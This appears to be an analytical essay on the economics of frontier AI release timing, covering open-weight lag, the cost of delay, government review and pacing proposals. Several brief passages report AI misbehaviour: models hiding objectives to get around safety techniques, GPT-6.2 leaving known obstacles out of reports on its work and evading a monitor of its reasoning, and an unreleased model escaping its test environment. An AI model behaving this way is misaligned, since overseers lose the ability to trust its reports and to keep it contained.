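Open-weight models put an outer limit on how long a closed model can earn, because many companies can sell the same open-weight model and compete on price. Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag by the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it.

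The lag of open-weight models has shown no clear trend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models could complete. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the lag of individual models on the day their weights came out. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, its successor K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December.

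The lag shrinks suddenly when someone releases a strong open-weight model, then grows by a day every day until the next one, so an average doesn't show how long the lag is at any given time. K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model on December 3, but by then it was 93 days behind. Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open-weight models took to catch up with the first closed model of each period, and found that the time halved with each new period. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 passed it 4.8 months later.

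Open-weight models lag further behind where the work is harder to imitate. They were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, compared with four to six months on public ones. Some of the apparent catching up therefore probably comes from practice on known tests.

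Customers may also keep paying for a closed model after an open-weight one matches it on tests. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better products around it.

On this evidence, labs had less time in 2026 to charge their highest price for an ability, although successors and open-weight rivals took about as long to arrive as before. A model can still bring in a lot of money in a short time. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's flagship for 75 days, and at a run rate of about $50 billion the company took in roughly $10 billion in that time, compared with $6 billion in GPT-5's four months. OpenAI's research spending has presumably risen too, so this doesn't show that GPT-6 was more profitable than GPT-5.

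Some of these limits begin before a model is released. Holding a model back delays distillation, but not rivals' own research. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two days after Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, and in late September both labs released cheaper models on the same day. Labs also lose some of their lead before they start selling a model. Cloutier and colleagues noted that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They estimated that about 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5, which is longer than any of the flagships above lasted after release before its lab replaced it.

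## What does a delayed release cost, and does it cost less if every lab waits?

In the passage Willison reprinted, Dean Ball argued that every week of delay cuts into the few months in which a lab recoups much of a model's training cost. He did not say how much a week's delay costs, but a simple formula gives a rough estimate.

### The cost for one lab

Suppose a rival will release a better model on a date that the lab can't change, and the lab's own new model stops bringing in extra profit on that day. A delay of d months then costs:

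cost of delay = d × (monthly gross profit with the new model − monthly gross profit from older models alone)

The cost of a delay depends largely on whether the model's sales period ends on a fixed date. GPT-5 and the products sold alongside it earned a gross profit of about $2 billion in four months, or $500 million a month. If GPT-5 had launched a month late but still had its full four months, OpenAI would have earned the same $2 billion, only one month later. At an interest rate of 10% a year, that delay costs about $17 million. If a rival's launch had fixed the end date, losing a month of sales could have cost up to $500 million.

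The $500 million estimate is an upper bound because it assumes OpenAI would have earned nothing without GPT-5. Many subscribers would have kept paying for its older models, so the table shows the cost if the new model accounts for 20%, 50% or 100% of gross profit.

Each percentage is the cost as a share of one year's spending. For OpenAI, that spending is the $23.8 billion Sevilla and colleagues estimated for 2025 ($15 billion on research and $8.8 billion on inference). For Anthropic, it is the $70.7 billion of computing commitments that fall due in the year starting in October 2026. The figure for Anthropic's gross profit, about $2.5 billion a month, is an estimate based on its third-quarter revenue and an outside analyst's estimate of a 44% margin.

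| Share of profit due to the new model | OpenAI with GPT-5, one month | OpenAI with GPT-5, three months | Anthropic in late 2026, one month | Anthropic in late 2026, three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.10 billion (0.4%) | $0.30 billion (1.3%) | $0.5 billion (0.7%) | $1.5 billion (2.1%) |
| 50% | $0.25 billion (1.1%) | $0.75 billion (3.2%) | $1.2 billion (1.8%) | $3.7 billion (5.3%) |
| 100% | $0.50 billion (2.1%) | $1.5 billion (6.3%) | $2.5 billion (3.5%) | $7.5 billion (10.6%) |

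The 20% row is probably the most accurate for a delay of a few weeks. When OpenAI fell behind its rivals in the autumn of 2026, it kept its existing revenue, but after two months it was earning about $1 billion a month less than planned, a shortfall of about a fifth. This is only a rough guide, because the plan may have been unrealistic and OpenAI had a new model on sale for part of that time.

It also suggests that the cost of a delay grows faster than its length. If OpenAI's revenue shortfall widened steadily from zero, the company missed about $0.25 billion in the first month and $0.75 billion in the second, and would miss $1.25 billion in the third at the same pace. The formula uses the same cost for every month, so it probably overstates the cost of a short delay and understates the cost of a long one.

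Delays also add up when a lab delays every release. OpenAI replaced its flagship model every 68 days on average between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, a lab that held back every model for 30 days while its rivals held back none would have an unreleased model better than its released one 44% of the time. With GPT-5's profits and a 50% share, this would cost about $1.3 billion a year.

Using gross profit assumes that when the lab sells less, it saves the cost of inference or finds an equally valuable use for the chips. But many of the labs' contracts require payment even if the chips go unused. If the spare chips sat idle, the lab would lose all the extra revenue, not just the profit, and the GPT-5 figures in the table would roughly triple. In practice a lab would use the chips for research, but that wouldn't bring in money for this year's bills.

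### Lost customers and avoided damage

The formula leaves out two effects that could each be larger than the lost profit. The first is that some customers may leave during the delay and never return. On GPT-5's figures, if customers who supplied 2% of OpenAI's gross profit had left for two years, OpenAI would have lost another $0.24 billion, about as much as from the month's delay itself in the 50% row.

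A delay can also save money if the lab uses the time to find and fix a serious flaw. A one-month delay that costs $0.25 billion pays for itself if it reduces the chance of $25 billion of damage by one percentage point. Nobody knows the probabilities, but the possible damage is large. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

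A lab may count only part of that damage, because much of it would fall on other people and no company can pay out more than it has. Liability law can make the lab pay for some of the harm to others. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but thought liability alone would not give labs the right incentives.

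Over time, a month of extra testing may also prevent less damage. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that the company may become less able to measure how well they are aligned.

### If every lab waits

If all the leading labs delay their next models by a month, each model is also overtaken a month later. GPT-5 would still have had its four months as OpenAI's flagship, and OpenAI's main loss would have been the $17 million of interest. A permanent 30-day wait would also be much cheaper if every lab observed it, because every release date would move back once and no lab would keep falling behind the others.

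The labs' fixed payments would continue, though. Anthropic's commitments for the coming year average $5.9 billion a month. At October's rate of sales, it takes in about $6.8 billion a month, so it could pay these commitments from revenue, with little left for anything else. OpenAI is spending about $3.8 billion a month more than it takes in, and would continue to whether it waited alone or with others. Waiting together protects a lab from losing customers to the other labs, but it doesn't provide the growth that both companies' spending plans assume. Some of that growth comes from work that today's models can't do.

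Developers outside the agreement would also catch up. If they took a quarter of the business that a lab would lose by waiting alone, a month's shared delay would cost about $0.06 billion in the 50% row for GPT-5, instead of $0.25 billion.

That share would grow as the wait went on. In September 2026, open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind the best closed ones. If their developers kept up their pace while the leading labs released nothing, the gap between released models would shrink to about 3.4 months after one month and close after four or five. Open-weight developers might slow down without new models to distill. A shared wait is cheap for a month or two but could be very expensive after half a year, because customers could then buy a better model from a developer who hadn't waited.

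If every lab delayed its releases, a lab that had just released the leading model would gain, and a lab about to overtake it would lose. A slowdown may even benefit the leading labs as a group. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepted that their calls for one may be sincere, but argued that it would also help them strategically by giving them the time they need to deal with the backlogs created by rapid progress.

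### The US review before release

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government can examine the strongest new models for up to 30 days before release. This need not delay a release, because the review could run alongside a lab's own testing. By an outside estimate, about 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5, which is easily enough time for both. The review would delay a release by a month only if the lab finished everything else first and then had to wait.

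The first months were less orderly than that. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI on June 25 to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The reported reason, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, was concern about the model's cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI offered a preview to a small group of partners, and the government was reportedly approving access "customer by customer." Tech Brew thought this made the voluntary review look less optional.

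OpenAI released the model generally on July 9, two weeks after the request. The company's revenue was then about $2.3 billion a month. Assuming GPT-5's 30% margin, the formula gives a cost of about $60 million if a fifth of OpenAI's profit depended on the new model, and $300 million if all of it did. Neither amount would make much difference to OpenAI's ability to pay for computing.

The wait may have been useful. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, and that he called the government's technical abilities impressive.

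Uncertainty was probably a bigger problem for OpenAI than the two-week delay. Altman told staff that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model," and the Center for AI Safety reported that the company wanted a clearer approval process. A lab can plan its launch and its use of chips around a known 30-day wait, but if it needs permission for each customer, it doesn't know what value of d to use in the formula.

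A review also costs a lab more if its rivals don't face one. When the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities, according to Lawfare. Anthropic therefore bore the cost of waiting by itself, at least until the request to OpenAI two weeks later. Fortune (2026) argued that the US was still running essentially a licensing regime even after the government lifted the controls on Anthropic.

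Mowshowitz's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* quotes the commentator Andrew Curran, who pointed out that the policy slows releases but not development. During a review, a lab can use the new model to help build the next one. The public therefore sees models later, but the labs' private models are no weaker.

### Agreed limits on capability

Proposals from late 2026 would slow development itself. On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they want labs to agree on these limits and to have safeguards ready before each increase in capability.

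OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions of the next token are on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens, so a lower number is better. Labs would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him admitting that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

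Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures too and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that perplexity has drawbacks as a limit. It measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the second, reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve problems and write code.

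*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text. GPT-4o scored 127 on a general measure of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Lorica summarizes Kaplan's concern that labs under a limit would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and would use the time to find better training methods.

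Because of this weakness, the limit would cost labs far less than a ban on new releases. A lab that had reached the limit could still release better products, cut its running costs and sell to new customers. A limit that leaves labs freer to improve their products costs them less, but it also slows AI less.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, raised two further problems. The first is that a lab could cheat. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing one, yet could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

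The second problem is what they call an overhang, progress that labs have made but not yet used. Labs would keep discovering better training methods during the wait. Someone could steal these methods, or a lab that left the agreement could apply them all at once and quickly return to something close to the old trend. The overhang means a lab loses less by waiting, since it keeps much of its progress for later, but it also makes breaking the agreement more rewarding. Larsen and colleagues still supported the proposal, because it would gain some time and labs could tighten the rules later.

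Another approach is to limit the computing power that labs use to make AI more capable. Under the definition in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026), labs could use the rest to improve safety and to give outsiders access to their models. Chips that a lab has already promised to pay for would therefore not have to sit idle, and those serving customers would still earn money.

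### Anthropic's position on slowing down

Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will slow down with the rest of the industry but not alone, and that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do.

Anthropic had taken a similar position earlier in the year. In February, it dropped its promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Fortune (2026) reported Kaplan's explanation that stopping alone while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone." In June, Anthropic called for a coordinated and verifiable way to slow or pause development if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage, according to The Irish Times (2026). It said it would slow down if other leading companies and governments accepted the same conditions. Wealth Professional's *Why would an AI company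 headed for an IPO* quotes Anthropic's concern that a slowdown that let "the least cautious actors" catch up could leave everyone less safe.

Anthropic presents this mainly as a safety argument, though it also fits the company's commercial interests. Cost is a weak reason to refuse a short delay. Even if all of Anthropic's gross profit depended on the new model, waiting a month while other labs did not would cost it an amount equal to about 3.5% of the coming year's computing commitments, and the company has far more cash than that. Cost is a much stronger reason to refuse an open-ended pause, during which rivals could take its customers.

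An agreement among American labs would still leave out Chinese ones. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warned in its S-1 that tighter regulation in the West could let competitors in less regulated regions innovate and grow faster. Amodei was less worried in his second essay on pacing. By Mowshowitz's account, he argued that the US has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. He supports legislation with a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

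### Does the data center build-out need a worldwide market?

Ball also argued that companies are building data centers on the assumption that American labs can sell to nearly the whole world. He wrote that no company would spend $100 billion on a data center if it could sell its best models only to "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access."

The arithmetic supports him if the restriction lasts. If only 100 companies could buy from Anthropic, they would have to spend an average of about $700 million each over the coming year just to cover Anthropic's computing commitments for that year. A few very large companies might spend that much, but it is hard to imagine a hundred doing so. Anthropic would still owe Google and Amazon the same minimum payments.

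Ball's argument is weaker against a short restriction on only the newest models. The labs could still sell their older models around the world, and those bring in most of their revenue. Anthropic also signed or amended about $245 billion of computing contracts after June 2026, so it and its suppliers evidently did not expect the government to limit it to 100 customers for long.

The government could also choose something in between. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) describes a possible system in which different countries receive different versions of the same American model. Graylin and Rosenwasser doubt that export controls can stop frontier AI from spreading, and think current US strategy has put the country's AI economy on a shaky foundation. Under a tiered system, labs would keep a worldwide market but would have to sell a weaker product abroad.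 Foreign customers would have little reason to pay extra for the export version if it was no better than an open-weight model about four months behind the frontier.

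## Have labs released sooner or tested less because they needed money?

A delay of a few weeks costs a lab little compared with its computing bills. Managers may hurry anyway, because they fear losing customers for good or can't foresee how long a delay will last. Release dates, leaks and the companies' own explanations give some evidence of why they have hurried. Most documented cases involve OpenAI, which may hurry more than its rivals or may have more staff who talk to reporters.

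### How often the labs release flagships

The table lists flagship releases since spring 2025, with the number of days since the same lab's previous one.

| OpenAI | Days | Anthropic | Days | Google | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 16, 2025 | | Opus 4, May 22, 2025 | | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 25, 2025 | |
| GPT-5, August 7 | 113 | Opus 4.1, August 5 | 75 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 18 | 238 |
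| GPT-5.1, November 12 | 97 | Opus 4.5, November 24 | 111 | Gemini 4 Argon, October 13, 2026 | 329 |
| GPT-5.2, December 11 | 29 | Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | 73 | Gemini 4 Neon, November 18 | 36 |
| GPT-5.4, March 5, 2026 | 84 | Opus 4.7, April 16 | 70 | | |
| GPT-5.5, April 23 | 49 | Fable 5, June 9 | 54 | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 9 | 77 | Fable 5.1, September 1 | 84 | | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 3 | 56 | Fable 5.2, November 9 | 69 | | |
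| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 17 | 75 | | | | |

The table leaves out Opus 4.8, which came between Opus 4.7 and Fable 5. It also leaves out Google's revisions of Gemini 3, so the gaps between Google's releases look longer than they were.

OpenAI signed several of its largest computing contracts in the second half of 2025, and at about that time the gaps between its releases fell from 113 and 97 days to an average of 62. But Cloutier and colleagues found that the leading labs had already sped up their releases in September 2024, before those contracts existed. Anthropic's computing commitments grew by hundreds of billions of dollars during 2026, but its releases came no faster at the end of the year than at the start.

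A lab that sells its improvements in small steps, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, also releases more often even if it tests each step as carefully as before. Evidence that a lab rushed therefore has to come from its decisions about individual releases.

### Shorter safety tests at OpenAI in 2025

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety testing. Eight people familiar with the tests told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to assess new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relayed that some had less than a week, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months, and that one current tester called the change "reckless."

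The reports don't name the person who made the decision, but they give competition as the reason. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* says OpenAI wanted to keep its lead over rival labs. The headline echoes Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work until 2024 and said when he left that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products."

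OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation probably explains some of the change, since a set of questions that once took a team weeks can take a computer hours. Automation helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, also wrote that month that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time.

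The newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story a week later, and a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated safety framework. A former employee told the newsletter that details of safety procedures were "very siloed" even inside OpenAI, and that it was hard to know what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises. That is worrying, but it also means that the eight sources may each have seen only part of the testing.

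A shortage of cash probably does not explain this case. OpenAI had announced a $40 billion funding round eleven days before the story appeared, and most of its largest computing contracts came later. However, it no longer had the comfortable lead it had when it tested GPT-4.

### The "code red" and GPT-5.2

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and it topped several public rankings. On December 1, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo telling staff it was "a critical time for ChatGPT" (Fortune, 2025). Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, which meant delaying other projects, including advertising.

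Four days later, The Verge reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* that OpenAI had also moved a launch, bringing GPT-5.2 forward from later in December to December 9 because of pressure from competitors. The model came out on December 11. Some employees had reportedly asked for more time to improve it, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*.

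Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, disputed part of this. She told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular." In *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, Kahn (2025) reported that the company had worked on GPT-5.2 for many months. Some business customers had been testing it for several weeks, so a usable version existed before the memo.

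These accounts are compatible, because Altman could have moved up the launch without shortening the months of work before it. If the original date was in December, he moved it up by 20 days at most. Tech Trenches' *When Announcements Replace Innovation* puts the change at two to three weeks, which would be right only if OpenAI had planned to launch around Christmas or later.

It is also unclear whether safety testing suffered. The employees reportedly wanted to make the model better, a different complaint from the one in April. Simo said OpenAI releases models only when it is confident it has followed its safety protocols, and none of these reports identifies a test that OpenAI skipped.

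Money was a factor. Tech Trenches quotes a memo in which Altman told employees that Gemini 3 could create "economic headwinds" for OpenAI. In *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, Keegan suggested that Altman feared being unable to pay for $1.4 trillion of deals, though this was Keegan's own reading of the memo.

The decision to postpone advertising makes a short-term need for cash less likely, because a company struggling to pay its next bills would be unlikely to delay a new source of income. The delay makes more sense for a company afraid of losing users, since both subscriptions and advertising depend on them.

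The earlier launch also couldn't have brought in much money by itself. OpenAI's revenue was about $1.7 billion a month, at a gross margin of roughly 30%. Even if half of its gross profit had depended on GPT-5.2, 20 extra days of sales would have earned it about $170 million. If money was the reason for launching early, Altman would have had to care much more about where customers went over the following year than about those extra sales.

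### The launch of GPT-6.2

GPT-6.2 is the clearest case of a model that customers thought was unfinished. OpenAI released it on November 17, 2026, eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and a day before Google released Gemini 4 Neon. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* called it "a new standard for professional work."

Many early testers disagreed. Eight minutes after the launch, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called it basically unusable, according to 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who is usually patient with new models, found it very unstable and said it was OpenAI's first frontier release since GPT-4.5 to show no visible progress. Other testers complained that the models got stuck in loops, gave up on tasks too early and wrote confusing summaries, though some praised Astra for finding problems that other models had missed.

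OpenAI partly agreed with the critics. Altman wrote on launch day that the company had "more work ahead" to make the models nice to work with (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). Thibault Sottiaux, also of OpenAI, said the company had made substantial changes in the last three to four days before launch and that some reviewers had missed them (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

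Sottiaux meant this as a defense, but it leaves unclear which version the safety testers saw. If the late changes altered the model itself, OpenAI had only a few days to repeat its tests on the final version. If they affected only the software around it, the earlier results would mostly still apply. Former staff had raised a similar problem in the 2025 Financial Times story, saying OpenAI tested earlier versions of some models than the ones it released. OpenAI replied that the versions were basically identical.

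OpenAI did test GPT-6.2 extensively for safety, and it published unflattering results in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on launch day. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed them in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI had found the models easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, and it changed what they refuse to do. Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading a monitor that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI for its openness but doubted that its precautions would be enough when it mattered most.

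So OpenAI found problems, fixed some of them and released the models anyway. Whether that was hasty depends on how serious the remaining problems were, which people outside the company can't easily judge.

OpenAI needed good news that month. By November 6 it had raised only about $11 billion of the $20 billion it wanted, and it had to give investors more time, Huxiu reported. A successful launch might have helped, but OpenAI had other reasons to release a model that week. Two rivals had new models out or about to appear, and customers had been asking for this one for weeks, according to 钛媒体's *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机*. Seven weeks earlier, when it was already trying to raise the money, OpenAI had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons, giving up a launch that might have helped it with investors. Sales barely grew after GPT-6.2 came out, so rushing the release doesn't seem to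 have brought in much money.

### Safety rules that depend on competitors

Leading labs have also made allowances for competition in their safety rules. The week after the Financial Times story, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs. The new version let OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protections. It also removed mass manipulation from the list of critical risks, the change Goldman and Kahn (2025) focused on in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

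To relax its safeguards under the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the rival has done this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic's policy of October 2024 similarly said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another company passed the same danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 said that the company's adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

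None of these clauses lets a lab drop a safeguard because sales are weak. But a lab is most likely to lose customers just after a rival releases a strong model, which is also when it could use such a clause. Google's framework included one even though Google can pay for its research from other profits, so a lab does not need heavy computing bills to want one.

### Would the labs have hurried without the bills?

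Rivalry, pride, the wish for user feedback and the need for money all give a lab reason to release quickly, so nobody can tell from a fast release alone which of them mattered.

Competitive and financial pressures are also hard to separate in principle, partly because a rival's launch threatens a lab's sales. Fiegerman (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had spent a year "one-upping each other" with new models to win business customers and justify their valuations. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in December 2026 that the company invests in AI to create revenue and uses the revenue to develop more AI, according to Huxiu.

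OpenAI uses up cash much faster than Anthropic, but the two labs released flagship models at about the same rate. OpenAI released one every 68 days on average after GPT-5.2, and Anthropic one every 70 days after Opus 4.5. This is weak evidence that losing cash did not make OpenAI release models much faster. The comparison can't rule out an effect from computing contracts, because both labs have signed enormous ones.

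Google would be a better test because its advertising profits can cover its AI research, but its release dates are hard to interpret. It went most of a year between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, and by September 2026 it had been behind the leaders for quite some time. Perhaps Google could afford to wait, or perhaps it had nothing better to release. It then released several frontier models in just over a month.

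The evidence that Google has hurried is clearer. It declared its own "code red" in December 2022, when ChatGPT seemed to threaten its search business. In April 2023, Bloomberg reported that employees had urged Google not to launch Bard, its first answer to ChatGPT, because Bard gave bad and sometimes dangerous advice. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing the model's safety documentation. Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company was launching models faster to keep up with the industry.

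A lab can therefore rush a release even if it doesn't depend on AI sales to pay for its computing. But Google was still protecting a very profitable business, so its behavior is much stronger evidence against debt as the main cause of rushed releases than against commercial motives in general.

Safe Superintelligence fits the opposite view, since it has no sales to protect and has apparently released nothing. But its founders set out to avoid commercial products, so its finances may be as much a result of its patience as a cause.

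OpenAI slowed down in August and September 2026, even as financial pressure was growing. It paused some of its frontier training on safety grounds after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Investors were unhappy. OpenAI's revenue had grown by only 18% between the first and second quarters, and its quarterly operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, according to Yicai's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026). The safeguards also required more computing. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the inference computing being monitored.

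Some people online suspected that the company was using safety to excuse a disappointing training run, and Yicai noted that outsiders could hardly tell whether this was true. OpenAI paused its most advanced training again in September. Huxiu reported that the company later acknowledged this pause had hurt it competitively.

The August pause did not stop OpenAI's next launch. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, disclosed early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest danger level in the company's framework. Sixteen days later, OpenAI began a phased release of GPT-6 Astra (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). By then, OpenAI had confirmed that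 the model met the threshold, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026).

OpenAI may have had its safeguards ready, since it had known about the risk for some weeks. Even so, it was more willing to slow down research that would pay off later than to delay a model that was nearly ready to sell. A shortage of money could explain that choice, but so could competition from Anthropic, which had just launched Fable 5.1.

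Stronger proof would be an internal document that tied a launch date to a revenue target or a funding round. The closest public document is Greg Brockman's December 2026 memo, in which he told staff to favor work that brings in money soon, but OpenAI had made all of these release decisions before he sent it.

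## What happened to revenue when labs held back their best models?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each kept their strongest model from most customers for a time, sometimes by choice and sometimes because the US government intervened. Anthropic's sales grew faster in the spring, when its best model was not available to the public, than in late summer, when it was. Much else changed over those months, so holding the model back may still have reduced sales.

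The table lists the four main episodes, with prices in dollars per million input and output tokens.

| Episode | Dates in 2026 | Who had access | Price | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7 to June 9 | Just over 50 organizations at first | $25 / $125 | Misuse in cyberattacks |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 12 to July 1 | No customers | $10 / $50 when on sale | Government order |
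| GPT-5.6 preview | Late June to July 9 | A small group of partners | $5 / $30 for Sol at general release | Government request |
| Split between Fable and Mythos | From June 9 | Fable for everyone, Mythos for approved organizations | $10 / $50 for both at launch | Misuse in cyberattacks and biology |

### Mythos Preview

A data leak revealed Mythos to the public in March, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic announced the model in April and offered it only through Project Glasswing, a program for finding security flaws in important software before attackers do. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organizations. Mythos cost five times as much as Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released to everyone later that spring, but Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million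 of free use.

The day before the announcement, Anthropic said its run rate had passed $30 billion. In late May, it said the figure had passed $47 billion earlier that month, according to Willison's (2026) list of these statements.

Mythos can't have brought in much of the extra $17 billion. To account for even a tenth of that, the 50 or so organizations would have had to spend more than $30 million a year each, on top of their free credits. Nearly all the growth must have come from models that anyone could buy. Anthropic kept improving those models, releasing Opus 4.7 nine days after it announced Mythos, and then Opus 4.8.

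The next table compares this growth with growth in the months before and after. The rates are approximate because Anthropic usually said it had passed a round number without giving the date.

| Period in 2026 | Anthropic's best model on general sale | Run rate | Growth per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 to February 12 | Opus 4.5, then Opus 4.6 | $9 billion to $14 billion | $3.5 billion (36%) |
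| February 12 to April 6 | Opus 4.6 | $14 billion to $30 billion | $9 billion (54%) |
| April 6 to mid-May | Opus 4.6, then Opus 4.7 | $30 billion to $47 billion | $13 billion (41%) |
| Mid-May to July 31 | Opus models, with Fable 5 for three days in June and all of July | $47 billion to $65 billion | $7 billion (13%) |
| August and September | Fable 5, then Fable 5.1 | $65 billion to $71 billion | $3 billion (4%) |
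| October | Fable 5.1 | $71 billion to $81 billion | $10 billion (14%) |

Anthropic grew fastest in dollars while it was withholding Mythos, though its percentage growth had already begun to slow. If growth had continued at 54% a month, the run rate would have reached about $53 billion by mid-May instead of $47 billion. The $6 billion difference is a crude estimate of how much the restriction had reduced Anthropic's run rate by then. It is probably too high, because hardly any company grows at 54% a month for long.

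### The June withdrawal

Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale on June 9. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to turn off both models for everyone to be sure of complying, but its other models would stay on sale.

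Dujmovic's *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* explains why Anthropic did not simply block foreigners. A request to a model shows roughly where it came from, but not the user's citizenship. Many customers also reached Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so a nationality check would have needed those companies' help.

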